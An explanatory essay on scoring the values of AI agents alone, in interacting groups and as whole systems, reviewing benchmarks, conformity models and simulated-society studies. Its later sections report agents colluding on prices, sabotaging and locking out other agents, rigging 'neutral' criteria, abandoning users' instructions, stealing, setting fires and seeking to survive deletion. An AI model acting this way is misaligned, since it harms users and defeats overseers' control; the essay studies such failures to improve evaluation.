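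On the Life Values Inventory, privacy ranked last or second-to-last of the 14 values for 13 of the 14 models, and third-to-last for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The inventory concerns what people want from their own lives, so these low rankings may have little to do with whether an agent handling medical files would keep a patient's diagnosis confidential. An evaluator should check the definition and the tasks before using the inventory as a privacy indicator.

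The similarity may also come from the tasks. One model wrote all of them, and if it tended to make the private option slower or more awkward, every agent would score low on privacy. Testing people on the same tasks would help separate the two explanations. If the models really are this similar, a population that mixes models from several companies may be less diverse than its operators expect, and an agent that gives up privacy for other goals will probably interact with others that do the same.

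### The harness and added skills

To test the effect of the harness, Dong and colleagues moved three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5) from ReAct to more elaborate harnesses, namely the coding tools Codex and Claude Code and the personal assistant OpenClaw. Only Kimi ran on all of them. For each model and each of 31 values, they compared the highest and lowest adherence across harnesses. The gap exceeded one point in 74% of the 93 cases and two points in 26%. When they repeated the same runs, adherence typically varied by about 0.3 points.

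They conclude that changing the harness matters about as much as changing the model family. Their comparison isn't quite fair, because they compare gaps for single values with differences between models' averages, which are naturally smaller. A fairer comparison still supports the conclusion, at least for the moral foundations. In their published scores, the average gap per value is 1.6 points between harnesses and 1.8 points between the same three models on ReAct.

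A harness can change different models' scores in opposite directions. Codex lowered GPT-5.4's score for closed-mindedness from 5.96 to 3.29 and raised Kimi's from 4.18 to 7.67. An evaluator therefore has to test each combination of model and harness, and can't use Codex's effect on one model to correct another model's score.

Operators can also try to change an agent's values deliberately. Dong and colleagues gave each of the three models a target order of the moral foundations that was far from its usual one. They delivered it either in a prompt or as a skill, a package of instructions and reference files that the harness makes available to the agent. Both versions had the same content, including definitions, rules for resolving conflicts and worked examples. The skill put an average of 3.7 of the five foundations in exactly the intended place, compared with 1.3 for the prompt. GPT-5.4 on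 Codex reproduced the whole target order.

These averages favor the skills, because they use the best harness for each model, while the prompts ran on ReAct. When the full results are compared on the same harness, across all seven combinations of model and harness, skills put an average of 2.7 of the five values in the right position and prompts put 1.0. A random order would also get one right on average, but the prompts did have some effect. For example, they moved authority to first place for Kimi every time.

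Skills lose their advantage over prompts in a second experiment with ten basic values, such as security, hedonism and tradition. In the same seven combinations, skills put an average of only 0.6 of the ten values in exactly the right place, and prompts again put 1.0. The skills for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi ranked security last, but security stayed in the top three in all five of their tests. Exact placement is a strict criterion for ten values, and GPT-5.4 on Codex did move stimulation to the top and universalism to the bottom as instructed. Still, Dong and colleagues overstate their findings when they call skills the more reliable way to steer agents. Skills worked better for a short list of moral values, and that result may not carry over to other lists.

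### What an individual score describes

An individual score applies only to a model in a given harness, with given instructions and tasks. GPT-5.4, for example, ranked fairness fourth when answering questions, first when acting on ReAct, and last when acting on Codex with a skill containing instructions to rank it last. None of these is the model's true ranking, and the most useful one for a city comes from the setup most like its own booking system.

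Zeng and colleagues describe human value systems as also elastic and dependent on context, so a score that changes with the situation isn't necessarily a sign of bad measurement. An evaluator can report the exact model version, harness, skills, task set and judge next to each score, and repeat the test when one of them changes. If the company behind the booking agents updates the harness over the weekend, Friday's privacy score may no longer hold on Monday, even though the model is the same.

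The scores also don't show whether an agent is aligned. Dong and colleagues present their results as descriptions of behaviour and explicitly not as certification that an agent is ready for use. Scoring 8 rather than 5 for loyalty doesn't make an agent better. For example, a booking agent with strong loyalty to its own residents could be less willing to swap appointments.

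## Scoring a group of interacting agents

A booking agent may base its decision to offer a swap, and what it reveals to get one, on what it sees other agents do. Testing the agent alone can't show this, so the evaluator has to vary the behaviour it sees from other agents, record how its choices change, and work out what happens when every agent in the group reacts the same way.

Suppose the 100 agents in the clinic example can read one another's swap requests. Some attach the resident's diagnosis, which makes other agents more willing to help, while others withhold it. The city decided beforehand that agents should withhold it. One possible group score is the share of agents that withhold the diagnosis, but the same 100 agents can end up with very different scores depending on how they start.

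### Conformity and bias

De Marzo and colleagues, in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, put 50 copies of one model in a group and gave each copy one of two opposing opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step they picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other 49 agents' opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory and didn't see its own previous answer.

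They describe the state of the group with a single number, the collective opinion

m = (N_a − N_b) / N.

Here N is the number of agents in the group, N_a is the number who hold the first opinion, and N_b is the number who hold the second. If 80 of the 100 booking agents withhold diagnoses and 20 disclose them, m is 0.6. An even split gives 0, and unanimity gives 1 or −1.

One example uses Google's Gemma 3 27B and the opinions "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". Groups that started evenly split always moved towards self-identification. When 70% of the agents started with biological sex classification, some runs ended near one extreme and some near the other. When 90% started with it, almost every run stayed with it. In other cases, the starting split didn't affect the direction. Gemma groups moved to renewable energy from any starting point, and groups of Meta's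 Llama 3.1 8B always moved to self-identification.

To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how likely one agent is to pick the first opinion at each value of m. The results for almost all models and topics fit the same S-shaped curve:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1. The parameter β measures conformity, or how sharply the agent reacts to the majority. The parameter h measures bias and is positive if the agent leans towards the first opinion. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, for example, an agent in an evenly split group picks the first opinion 69% of the time. If 90% of the group supports the second opinion, the agent picks the first 8% of the time.

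### When a group gets stuck

The curve for one agent also predicts where a whole group will settle. If every agent picks the first opinion with probability P(m), the group drifts towards a collective opinion of 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. It stops drifting when

m = tanh[β(m + h)].

On a graph with m on the horizontal axis, the left side of this equation is a straight line with a slope of 1, and the right side is the S-curve, whose steepest slope is β. The group can settle only where the two cross. If β is 1 or less, they cross once, on the side that the agents lean towards. If β is greater than 1 and the bias is small, they cross twice more on the opposite side. The outer of these two crossings is a metastable state, a collective position that persists even though the agents themselves lean the other way. The inner one is a tipping point, and a group on either side moves away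 from it.

A stronger bias shifts the S-curve until the two extra crossings meet and disappear. At that moment the line and the curve touch, so their slopes are equal. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]). Since tanh[β(m + h)] equals m at a crossing, this simplifies to

β(1 − m²) = 1, and therefore |m| = √(1 − 1/β).

For β = 2, |m| is √0.5, or about 0.707. Solving the first equation for h gives h = artanh(m)/β − m, where artanh is the inverse of tanh. With m = −0.707 this is −0.441 + 0.707, or about 0.27. A group with β = 2 can therefore keep a majority for the opinion its agents don't prefer if |h| is below about 0.27. An agent at this limit would pick its preferred opinion 74% of the time in an evenly split group, so conformity can override quite a strong preference. At β = 3 the limit rises to 0.43, and the 74% rises to 93%.

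Suppose the booking agents have β = 2 and a lean of h = 0.2 towards withholding diagnoses. The tipping point is then at m = −0.43, where about 72 of the 100 agents disclose. If 65 agents disclose at the start, the group will probably recover, and about 99 will eventually withhold. If 80 disclose at the start, the group will probably settle with about 94 disclosing.

De Marzo and colleagues estimated β and h for nine models and 100 pairs of opinions. The share of pairs in the metastable region was more than 60% for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 Flash model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. They then tested the boundary of this region by starting groups with 95% of agents on the wrong side, using 20 pairs per model and ten runs per pair. The boundary correctly separated the groups that stayed on the wrong side from those that recovered. This is good evidence for the theory, because β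 and h describe single choices, while the runs show what groups do over many steps.

The shares are less certain than the theory. The S-shape appeared with all five differently worded prompts tested, but β and h changed enough to move some pairs across the boundary. Most of the models also ran with reasoning off or at its minimum, and all of them are well behind the best models of late 2026. Larger models within a family tended to conform more, but the effect was strong in only one of three families.

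### What "misaligned" means in this study

De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned when it holds the opposite of the position it would reach from an even start. This definition does not refer to human values. Their pairs include cats and dogs, and pizza and pasta, so a group that leans towards cats but stays with dogs counts as misaligned. If the booking agents leaned towards disclosing diagnoses, a stable majority that withheld them would also count as misaligned, even though the city wanted them withheld. The collective opinion m can serve as an indicator for a value only after someone has decided which option is right.

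It is also hard to tell from the study how each agent behaves alone, because the researchers estimated h from agents that saw other agents' opinions. The agents only stated opinions, and they might have chosen differently when acting, as the models in Dong and colleagues' benchmark did.

To study outside pressure, De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them. In the gender example, the group shifted and did not shift back after the stubborn agents were removed. This took 35 stubborn agents against 50 ordinary ones, or 41% of the whole group, which hardly fits the abstract's description of "small numbers". They report that fewer than 10% can be enough for some pairs deep in the metastable region. In the energy example, even with 225 stubborn agents, the group returned to its original position once they were removed.

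### Shared bias or mutual influence

If nearly all agents in a group agree, they may have influenced one another, or they may all have had the same preference to begin with. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, separates the two with a method from statistical physics that needs only a log of the agents' choices. Copies of a small model sat on a square grid. Each saw whether its four neighbours were in the state "yes" or "no" and chose its own state. De Nobili then fitted the equation

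log[P / (1 − P)] = 2(h̃ + J̃k),

where P is the probability of choosing "yes" and k is the number of "yes" neighbours minus the number of "no" neighbours. The term h̃ is the shared bias, and J̃ is the influence of each neighbour.

For Llama 3.1 8B at the least random setting, the bias h̃ was about 2.8 and the influence of each neighbour J̃ was about 0.35. With these values, an agent whose four neighbours all say "no" still says "yes" about 94% of the time. Four neighbours together can contribute up to 1.4, which is half the bias. De Nobili concludes that bias is about eight times as strong as influence, which exaggerates the difference because it compares the bias with the influence of only one neighbour. Bias still dominates, and one of the other two models barely reacted to its neighbours.

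De Nobili infers that agreement among such agents is no stronger evidence than repeated answers from one agent. He is right, and this matters for systems that let several copies of a model vote. He also suggests that agreement becomes real evidence once influence outweighs bias, but this is doubtful because agents that copy one another don't answer independently either. Agreement is stronger evidence when agents have different information or make different mistakes.

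*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) uses a different test. It starts the same group from different average opinions and checks whether the group's final opinions differ. Agents gave their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. When asked how much of the Earth is covered by water, groups of Qwen3.7 Max ended near the correct answer of 71 whether their average started at 15 or 90. Groups of DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged their starting opinions. On debatable subjects such as remote work, groups of all four models tested did so too.

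Yang calls the Qwen pattern an artifact because the consensus comes from the model and not from the discussion. For value alignment, this may be the better result. A city would want its booking agents to return to withholding diagnoses whatever position they started from. The test is still useful because it shows whether a good group score depends on a favorable starting position.

Pairwise measures of influence clearly can't replace group measures, as another of Yang's findings shows. When a single neighbour changed its numerical opinion by one point, DeepSeek V4 Pro moved by 0.43 points and Claude Opus 4.8 by only 0.15. In written discussions among six agents, however, the Claude groups converged to within a few points, while the DeepSeek groups stayed far apart. Yang also measured how much an agent yielded to a group that wrote out its arguments. Across 16 models, this measure predicted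 convergence fairly well, with a correlation of −0.70 between yielding and the final spread of opinions. The evidence that the pairwise and group measures rank models in opposite orders is weaker (p = 0.07).

The outcome also depends on which agents can see each other. *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* describes agents that chose their own contacts and formed opposing camps. When the researchers imposed a random or fixed network instead, one camp dominated. Two equal camps and 100 undecided agents both give m = 0, so an evaluator should calculate m for each cluster of agents as well as for the whole group.

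### Bias that appears only in groups

A group can also develop a preference that its members didn't show on their own. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), agents play a naming game in pairs. Each agent picks a word without seeing the other's choice, and both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Agents remember their recent rounds but never see the whole group. The group still settles on a single word. It also shows collective bias, meaning that it settles on some words more often than others even when the agents' first choices are unbiased.

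Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that such results could equally come from what the models learned in training. They also object that the rules skew the outcome, because a match makes an agent discard its other words. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answer that this rule is a standard part of the game and doesn't explain the collective bias. They are right about the rule, since it treats all words alike. The objection about training data matters for anyone who uses the agents to learn about human societies, but an evaluator who wants to know what a group of agents will do can largely ignore it, because the bias has the same effect whatever its source.

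Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) show in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* how neutral agents can produce a biased group. They restricted the game to two words and a memory of five rounds, which allows 1,365 different memories, including an empty one. They recorded how likely each of four models was to pick each word for every possible memory, then simulated large groups from these probabilities without running the models again. Individual bias describes an agent's choice only when its memory is empty, so an agent with no individual bias can still favour one word for many of the other possible memories.

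Suppose agents choose between A and B with equal probability in the first round. After a mismatch, agents that chose A repeat it 60% of the time, while those that chose B repeat it only 50%. Each mismatch then gives A a small advantage that a test of first choices would not detect.

Flint and colleagues found that interaction in groups of 24 agents could strengthen an existing bias, create one or reverse it. The four models had nearly identical individual preferences between the words "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

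Group size also changed the results. When GPT-4o groups chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups got larger. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but chance averages out in a large one, so the word with a small advantage wins. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A test with too few agents can even be wrong about which word a larger group would favor. Llama preferred "straight" to "gay" individually, and this preference reversed only in groups of six or more.

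De Marzo and colleagues found that in groups of 20 to 500 agents, conformity stayed the same or grew with group size, while bias tended to shrink, so larger groups may get stuck more easily. This can be reconciled with Flint and colleagues' result that large groups become predictable, because agents in the naming game start with empty memories, which is similar to an even split, and large groups in both studies usually follow their bias from there. Flint and colleagues' theory also allows both words to be stable for some models, in which case a large group that started on the less favoured word could stay with it. An evaluator should therefore test a group at the size it will have in operation, and from several starting points.

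### Forecasting the response to pressure

Running every possible test on a large group would be expensive, and might be risky if the group is already in use. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) used a group's behavior without pressure to try to predict how it would respond to pressure. Twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B each decided whether to escalate security alerts to a human or dismiss them. They met in random pairs and remembered their last five encounters. The prompt rewarded them for matching their partner, so the pressure to conform was part of the instructions.

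Two of the alerts differed only in whether a minor log entry was missing or late. An agent working alone dismissed them with almost the same probability, 0.39 and 0.34. In a group, the gap grew to 0.28, and the alert that had been less likely to be dismissed became the more likely one. An audit of single agents would have missed both changes.

For the forecast, Magistrali and Shani first let the group work undisturbed. They calculated g(d), the average probability that an agent dismisses an alert when it remembers d dismissals among its last five partners. They then assumed that k of the N agents would be replaced by agents that always dismiss. If the remaining agents dismiss with probability m, a randomly chosen partner dismisses with probability

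φ = [(N − k)m + k] / N.

This determines how likely an agent is to remember each number of dismissals d, from zero to five, and g(d) is its response in each case. The forecast is the value of m for which the average of these responses, weighted by their probabilities, equals m.

As a simplified example, suppose g(d) rises linearly from 0.4 with no remembered dismissals to 0.7 with five, so the average response is 0.4 + 0.3φ. Without added pressure, φ equals m, and solving m = 0.4 + 0.3m gives m = 0.57. If four of the twelve agents always dismiss, φ is (8m + 4)/12, and the same calculation gives m = 0.625. The other eight agents would therefore dismiss somewhat more often. Evaluators can forecast this without first putting the group under pressure.

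In the experiment, the forecasts for two, four and five such agents were 0.599, 0.654 and 0.680, and the measured values were 0.606, 0.658 and 0.685. The errors are at most 0.007, but the values are also close together. Magistrali and Shani acknowledge that guessing 0.65 every time would have met their target of being within 0.05. Forecasts for groups of 24 and 48 agents also met the target but tended to be slightly too high. A forecast based on a single agent overestimated the undisturbed group's average by 0.18.

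Magistrali and Shani replaced half the agents with ones that always dismissed, then replaced those with ordinary agents after 5 or 30 rounds. In both cases, the average rate of dismissal returned close to its original level. Individual runs recovered less steadily. In a separate test, they removed the added agents only after at least three quarters of the others had dismissed for three rounds in a row. All four groups left this state after the removal, but each later fell back into it for a time.

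The same theory can explain both this result and the seemingly opposite one in De Marzo and colleagues' gender example, where the shift lasted. A group can have a second stable state only if the slope of its response curve exceeds 1 at some point. Magistrali and Shani's fitted curve has a maximum slope of 0.904, which implies only one stable state. However, the uncertainty range for that maximum extends above 1, so a second stable state can't be ruled out.

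The choice of model may explain much of the difference. Magistrali and Shani ran all their group experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, which De Marzo and colleagues found to be less conformist and less likely to get stuck than larger models. The recovery is therefore weak evidence about groups of more conformist models. Magistrali and Shani also tried models from three other families, but those models' answers to these alerts varied too little to support a forecast.

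They also tested whether agents resist pressure better when they can read one another's reasons. For one alert, the added agents raised the others' dismissal rate by 0.21 when reasons were hidden and had almost no effect when reasons were visible. In a later test with the other alert, visible reasons again reduced the effect of the pressure, but they made the agents dismiss the alert more often even without pressure, so these groups reached the three-quarters mark sooner. Visible reasons would have looked like a success if only resistance had been scored, so an evaluator also has to report the dismissal rate without pressure.

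The city could use the same method for its booking agents. It would count how often an agent discloses a diagnosis for each number of disclosures, from zero to five, that it has seen among recent swap requests, and estimate what would happen if a faulty update made ten agents disclose every time. The city would need to check this estimate in a simulation, especially if agents also argue for disclosure, because Magistrali and Shani's method counts choices and ignores arguments.

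### Prices, pooled information and conflicting goals

Opinions and coordination games are easy to score because there are only two options. In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments in which Claude agents had to trade, share information and work on the same software.

In one experiment, three to eight agents sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. Identical prices do not prove collusion, since competition between sellers with the same costs should also produce identical prices, close to the wholesale price. The markup is a better indicator. If the wholesale price is 10 and all the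 agents charge 15, buyers pay 50% more than under full competition. An evaluator who scored the sellers only on how well they cooperated would give them high marks for colluding.

A second experiment tested whether groups use what their members know. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. All four had facts that favored the wrong option, and some also had private facts that favored the right one. Across 400 episodes per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 picked the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin, because the shared facts misled them. Single agents with all the facts were right almost every time. The gap in accuracy between single agents and groups is a useful indicator because it separates poor judgment from a failure to share or use information.

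In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent relied on four sources, one of which sometimes lied, and the weaker models often failed to discount the liar. An agent that believes everyone does badly in this test, so making agents more trusting would be the wrong way to stop them from ignoring a lone dissenter, the failure measured in the previous test. Evaluators need both tests, because a change that improves one score may lower the other.

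Anthropic also measured cooperation in groups that built a computer game together. One indicator was the share of proposed code changes that made it into the final product. Two older models did badly on this, while Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did well. But a second indicator, the share of an agent's files that other agents had written, showed that Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview had mostly avoided conflicts by hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5 did well on both indicators.

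The most serious failures came from conflicting goals. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model tested soon treated the others as opponents and sabotaged their work. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and recorded whether each conflict ended by force, ended in a truce, ended with all but one agent giving up, or remained unresolved. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unresolved.

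In some Mythos episodes, one agent locked the others out, then later reversed this and agreed to a truce. An evaluator who recorded only the final outcome would miss the sabotage, which in a real company could already have damaged the system.

A truce can also leave users without what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. In many of the successful truces in Anthropic's experiment, the agents instead asked a human to step in, which is probably what the users would have wanted. Both kinds of ending count as truces, so the evaluator should also record whether the agents consulted anyone before they settled the matter.

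## Scoring the whole system over time

Group scores describe how agents treat one another, while a system score describes the states their behaviour produces, such as which residents a clinic has seen, how long the others have waited and whether the agents harmed anyone outside the population. These facts change from day to day, so an evaluator needs a way to score a whole sequence of states.

### Rules and the states they lead to

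Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, give a formal definition. They describe the world as a set of states, and a value as a preference over those states. For any two states s and s′, the number Prf(s, s′) expresses how much better s′ is than s in terms of the value, from −1 (much worse) to 1 (much better). A rule, such as a tax or a booking procedure, changes which states people's actions lead to. The rule is aligned with the value to the degree that the paths it produces lead to preferred states:

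Algn = Σ Prf(s, s′) / (total number of steps),

where the sum covers every step from a state s to the next state s′, on every path that is possible under the rule.

Suppose the clinics in the fictional city hold a new booking round every month, and the average waits in the two districts currently differ by 4 days. The gap can't exceed 10 days, so the city sets Prf to the reduction in the gap divided by 10. First-come, first-served booking has two possible paths. If the northern agents get even faster connections, the gap grows to 6 days and then to 10, and the steps score −0.2 and −0.4. If the southern agents catch up, the gap shrinks to 3 days and then to 2, and both steps score 0.1. The rule's alignment with equity is the average of the four scores, −0.1. Putting all requests in random order would close the gap almost completely in the first month and keep it closed. Those two steps score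 about 0.4 and 0, for an alignment of about 0.2.

This calculation treats both paths of the first rule as equally likely. If the bad path has a 90% chance, the alignment falls to −0.26, but at 10% it rises to 0.06 and the rule looks acceptable. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a simplification. An evaluator who can simulate the population can avoid this simplification by running the simulation many times, because likely paths then occur more often in the results.

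A second weakness is that intermediate steps cancel out of the total score whenever Prf is the difference between two states' scores. A gap that goes from 4 days to 10 and then to 2 has the same total score as one that goes from 4 to 3 to 2, although southern residents fared much worse on the first path. The city could also report the average gap over the two months, which is 6 days on the first path and 2.5 on the second.

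Sierra and colleagues tested their definition on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 6 points if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 9 and the other gets nothing. They compared three tax rules by sampling 20,000 paths of ten games each. When one player always made the same move and the other moved at random, a progressive tax was best aligned with equality. A flat tax of one third did no better than no tax, because their measure of equality divides the gap between the players by the richer player's total, and taking a third from both leaves that ratio unchanged.

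When both players moved at random, their gains evened out anyway and none of the taxes made a difference. So a rule's alignment depends on which agents act under it. First-come, first-served booking would be fair to both districts if all agents had equally fast connections. A city that has approved a rule for one population of agents should test it again when the agents change.

### A community that can die out

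CIVA, the simulated community in *Human Values Matter*, begins with 25 GPT-4o agents and three factories. Each day an agent can join a factory, explore, create a new agent or do nothing. It can also give resources away, propose merging two factories, or attack another agent, killing it if the attack succeeds. Every agent starts with enough resources for roughly a week, needs about one unit a day, and dies if it runs out.

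The factories have a combined capacity of 25 units a day, but one with n workers produces only a fraction of its capacity,

1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(n − 6))).

If the 25 agents spread out evenly, each factory runs at about two thirds of capacity, and the community produces about 17 of the 25 units it needs each day. Some agents will die unless they reorganise. If they merge all the factories into one, they produce almost 25 units a day.

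The researchers used the ten basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence, security, power and tradition. They switched one value on or off for all agents through the prompt and measured the normalised area under the population curve (nAUP). This is the community's average size over a run divided by its initial size, and it can exceed 1 because agents can create new agents. The score can hide how a run ends. A community that is twice its initial size for 25 days and extinct for the next 25 scores 1, the same as one that stays at its initial size for all 50. Evaluators should therefore report the final population alongside nAUP.

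Switching off benevolence or security made the community collapse quickly. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low, and conformity had little effect. Most surprisingly, the population boomed briefly when agents rejected tradition. Judging by the logs, these agents accepted newcomers and new arrangements more readily.

"Off" is a misleading name for these conditions. The prompt that removes benevolence tells agents to be indifferent to others' needs and focus on their own advantage, and the one that removes security tells them to embrace chaos, so it isn't very surprising that such a community collapses. Switching benevolence on only raised GPT-4o's questionnaire score for this value from 5.5 to 5.9 out of 6, while the opposite prompt lowered it to 1.2. Even so, the community did better with the benevolence prompt. In communities of 15 agents, the population score was nearly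 twice as high when all agents received this prompt as when 75% did. A small shift in questionnaire answers can therefore accompany a large change in community outcomes.

### How many agents it takes

The researchers also tested populations in which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of agents received a value prompt. They report abrupt changes, but at different shares in the main text and the appendix. For agents that reject benevolence, the main text reports the change at about 25%, while the appendix reports it at about 50% for benevolence and tradition in general. For agents that seek power, the main text reports the change at about 75%, and the appendix reports that the population score is already close to zero at about 50%.

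The experiment is too coarse to settle this. It used communities of 15 agents and three population runs for each share. Because the share is a probability, a community at 25% would typically have two to five agents with the prompt. Some threshold is plausible, and the same general pattern appeared with a Mistral model, but a specific figure such as 25% is not reliable enough for operators to use.

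To assess how far the community was from collapse, the researchers estimated whether it tended to grow or shrink at each population size. They found a stable size and, below it, a tipping point from which the community tended to die out. Without any value prompts, the distance between the two was 19 agents. When half the agents rejected benevolence, it fell to 5.4, so the community could survive far fewer deaths. It rose to 21.4 when half rejected tradition and fell to 11.2 when half rejected power. Too much emphasis on power was harmful, but rejecting it also made the community more fragile. In one log, agents that rejected power enforced equality so strictly that they had little reason to expand.

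This distance could serve as a leading indicator if an evaluator could estimate it for a working system. The researchers estimated it by starting communities at six different sizes, which an operator can hardly do with agents already in use. A system close to a tipping point should also recover more slowly from disturbances, so its deviations from normal should persist from one day to the next. In CIVA, the correlation between successive days rose from 0.985 to 0.993 when agents rejected benevolence. The increase fits the theory, but it would be hard to base an alarm on such a small difference.

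### Four indicators of resilience

*Human Values Matter* adds four indicators, based on a theory of how human communities cope with disasters. In the formulas, t indexes the T days of a run and N_t is the number of living agents on day t.

| Indicator | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Social capital | ½[Σ(C_t − B_t) / Σ(C_t + B_t) + 1] | Cooperative acts (C_t) compared with betrayals (B_t) |
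| Economic development | (1/T) Σ (1 − g_t) | Equality of resources, where g_t is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality |
| Information and communication | (1/T) Σ L_t / N_t | Share of agents in the largest cluster (L_t agents) in which messages can travel from any member to any other |
| Community competence | (1/T) Σ R_t / N_t | Resources produced (R_t) per agent |

A social capital of 0.9 means nine cooperative acts for every betrayal. Emphasising power reduced social capital from 0.9 to 0.7 and the communication score from 0.95 to 0.80, but raised output per agent. Emphasising tradition raised equality from 0.5 to 0.7 but slightly lowered the population.

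Three of the indicators include only living agents, so they can improve when agents die. If 25 agents work in one merged factory, each gets about 1 unit a day. If 13 of them die, the remaining 12 get about 1.8 units each, and community competence rises by almost 80%. Equality can also improve when the poorest agents starve. Deaths may explain part of the rise in output under power, so these scores are best read alongside the population curve. Social capital has a different weakness, because it relies on GPT-5 to recognise cooperation and betrayal in the logs. The researchers checked 30 excerpts and found no mistakes, but with so small a sample, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%.

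CIVA's main limitation is that it contains no people. It scores whether agents survive, and a population of agents could thrive while harming everyone it is meant to serve. In the clinic example, the booking agents' survival has no value in itself, because the city could replace all 100 overnight without making any resident worse off.

The area under a curve is still useful if the curve counts residents, such as those still waiting at the start of each day. Under the original booking rule, the share of northern residents still waiting falls by 10 percentage points a day, from 100% on day 1 to 10% on day 10. These shares add up to 5.5, the average northern wait in days. In the south, everyone waits ten days before the same decline begins, so the sum is 15.5. The city can follow both curves while residents are still waiting and see the districts diverge on the second day.

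### Emergence World

Measures of survival and harm in a simulation can give opposite results. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes five simulated towns of ten agents each, which ran for about two weeks in spring 2026. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), who built the platform, argue that changes such as behavioural drift appear only over such long periods. The towns had the same roles, buildings and rules, and differed only in the models running the agents. Agents had to earn energy to stay alive. The rules prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception, but the agents had tools for some of these acts, such as a command for setting fires.

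Barkley (2026) notes in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that Emergence AI is also a startup that helps small businesses build AI applications. The company's report ends with a call for formally verified safety systems. A company that sells agent software has an interest in such conclusions, so its counts deserve more weight than its interpretations.

| Model in the town | Recorded crimes | Survival |
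|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents alive on day 16 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2 | All dead within 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | Town ended after about 4 days |
| Mixed | 352 | Seven agents died |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crimes still rising at the end of the run |

The Gemini town recorded the 683 crimes, and Riethmüller's *Research simulation* also attributes them to Gemini. Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (2026) attributes 180 crimes to Grok, close to the company's figure of 183. The totals exaggerate the difference between the two towns, since both recorded about 46 crimes a day while they lasted.

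The GPT-5 Mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they also failed to do what they needed to survive. A safety score based only on crimes would rank their town second of the five. CIVA's population score couldn't exceed 0.47, because nobody was alive for the last eight of the 15 days. Similarly, a city's booking agents might never disclose a diagnosis only because they had stopped booking appointments. Any count of harmful acts needs to be paired with a measure of whether the system still does its job.

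The Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, but Claude agents in the mixed town did, including theft and intimidation. Emergence AI concludes that safety is a property of the whole "ecosystem" and suggests that safe agents can learn bad norms from others. A weak version of the first claim is well supported, because testing Claude agents alone failed to predict what they did in the mixed town. The claim about learned norms is more speculative, because the Claude agents may have copied the other agents, retaliated against them, or stolen because thieves had left them short of energy. An evaluator could test this by varying the number of thieves in the town and recording whether Claude agents steal before or after someone steals from them.

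The numbers are also uncertain. Emergence AI ran each setup several times and reports that the general pattern was consistent, but the published figures come from a single run that it considers representative. It doesn't explain how it counts crimes, so readers can't tell whether a failed theft counts, or whether a fire that destroys two homes is one crime or two. It also doesn't report how many of the 352 crimes in the mixed town the Claude agents committed.

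In the peaceful town, agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. Emergence AI interprets this as rubber-stamping and treats 55–85% as a healthier range. It doesn't justify that range, and the agents might have agreed because the proposals were good. Adding a few clearly harmful proposals would show whether the agents would reject them.

### Planned disturbances

The successor, Emergence World 2, tested how towns respond to trouble. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes eight towns, seven with a single model each and one with a mixture. The models were newer, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. After a few quiet days, the researchers sent the agents fraudulent messages on day 4. On day 10 they spread a false notice that human lawmakers planned to shut the town down, to see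 whether the agents would check it before acting. On day 13 they offered the agents access to other agents' private diaries and told them it came from a break-in.

The diary test is well designed because an agent that reads another's diary knows that the access is illegitimate, so the evaluator can interpret the act as a choice. In the tests with false messages, by contrast, a bad result could come from poor judgment or from indifference to the truth.

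According to Barkley, some agents accepted false information without checking it, voted to "kill" another agent, and looked for ways to survive deletion when they believed humans might end the experiment. Qubit reports that agents also committed theft and burned down a building. Such accounts are hard to compare across models. A better indicator would be the share of agents that checked the false information before acting on it, out of all agents that read it.

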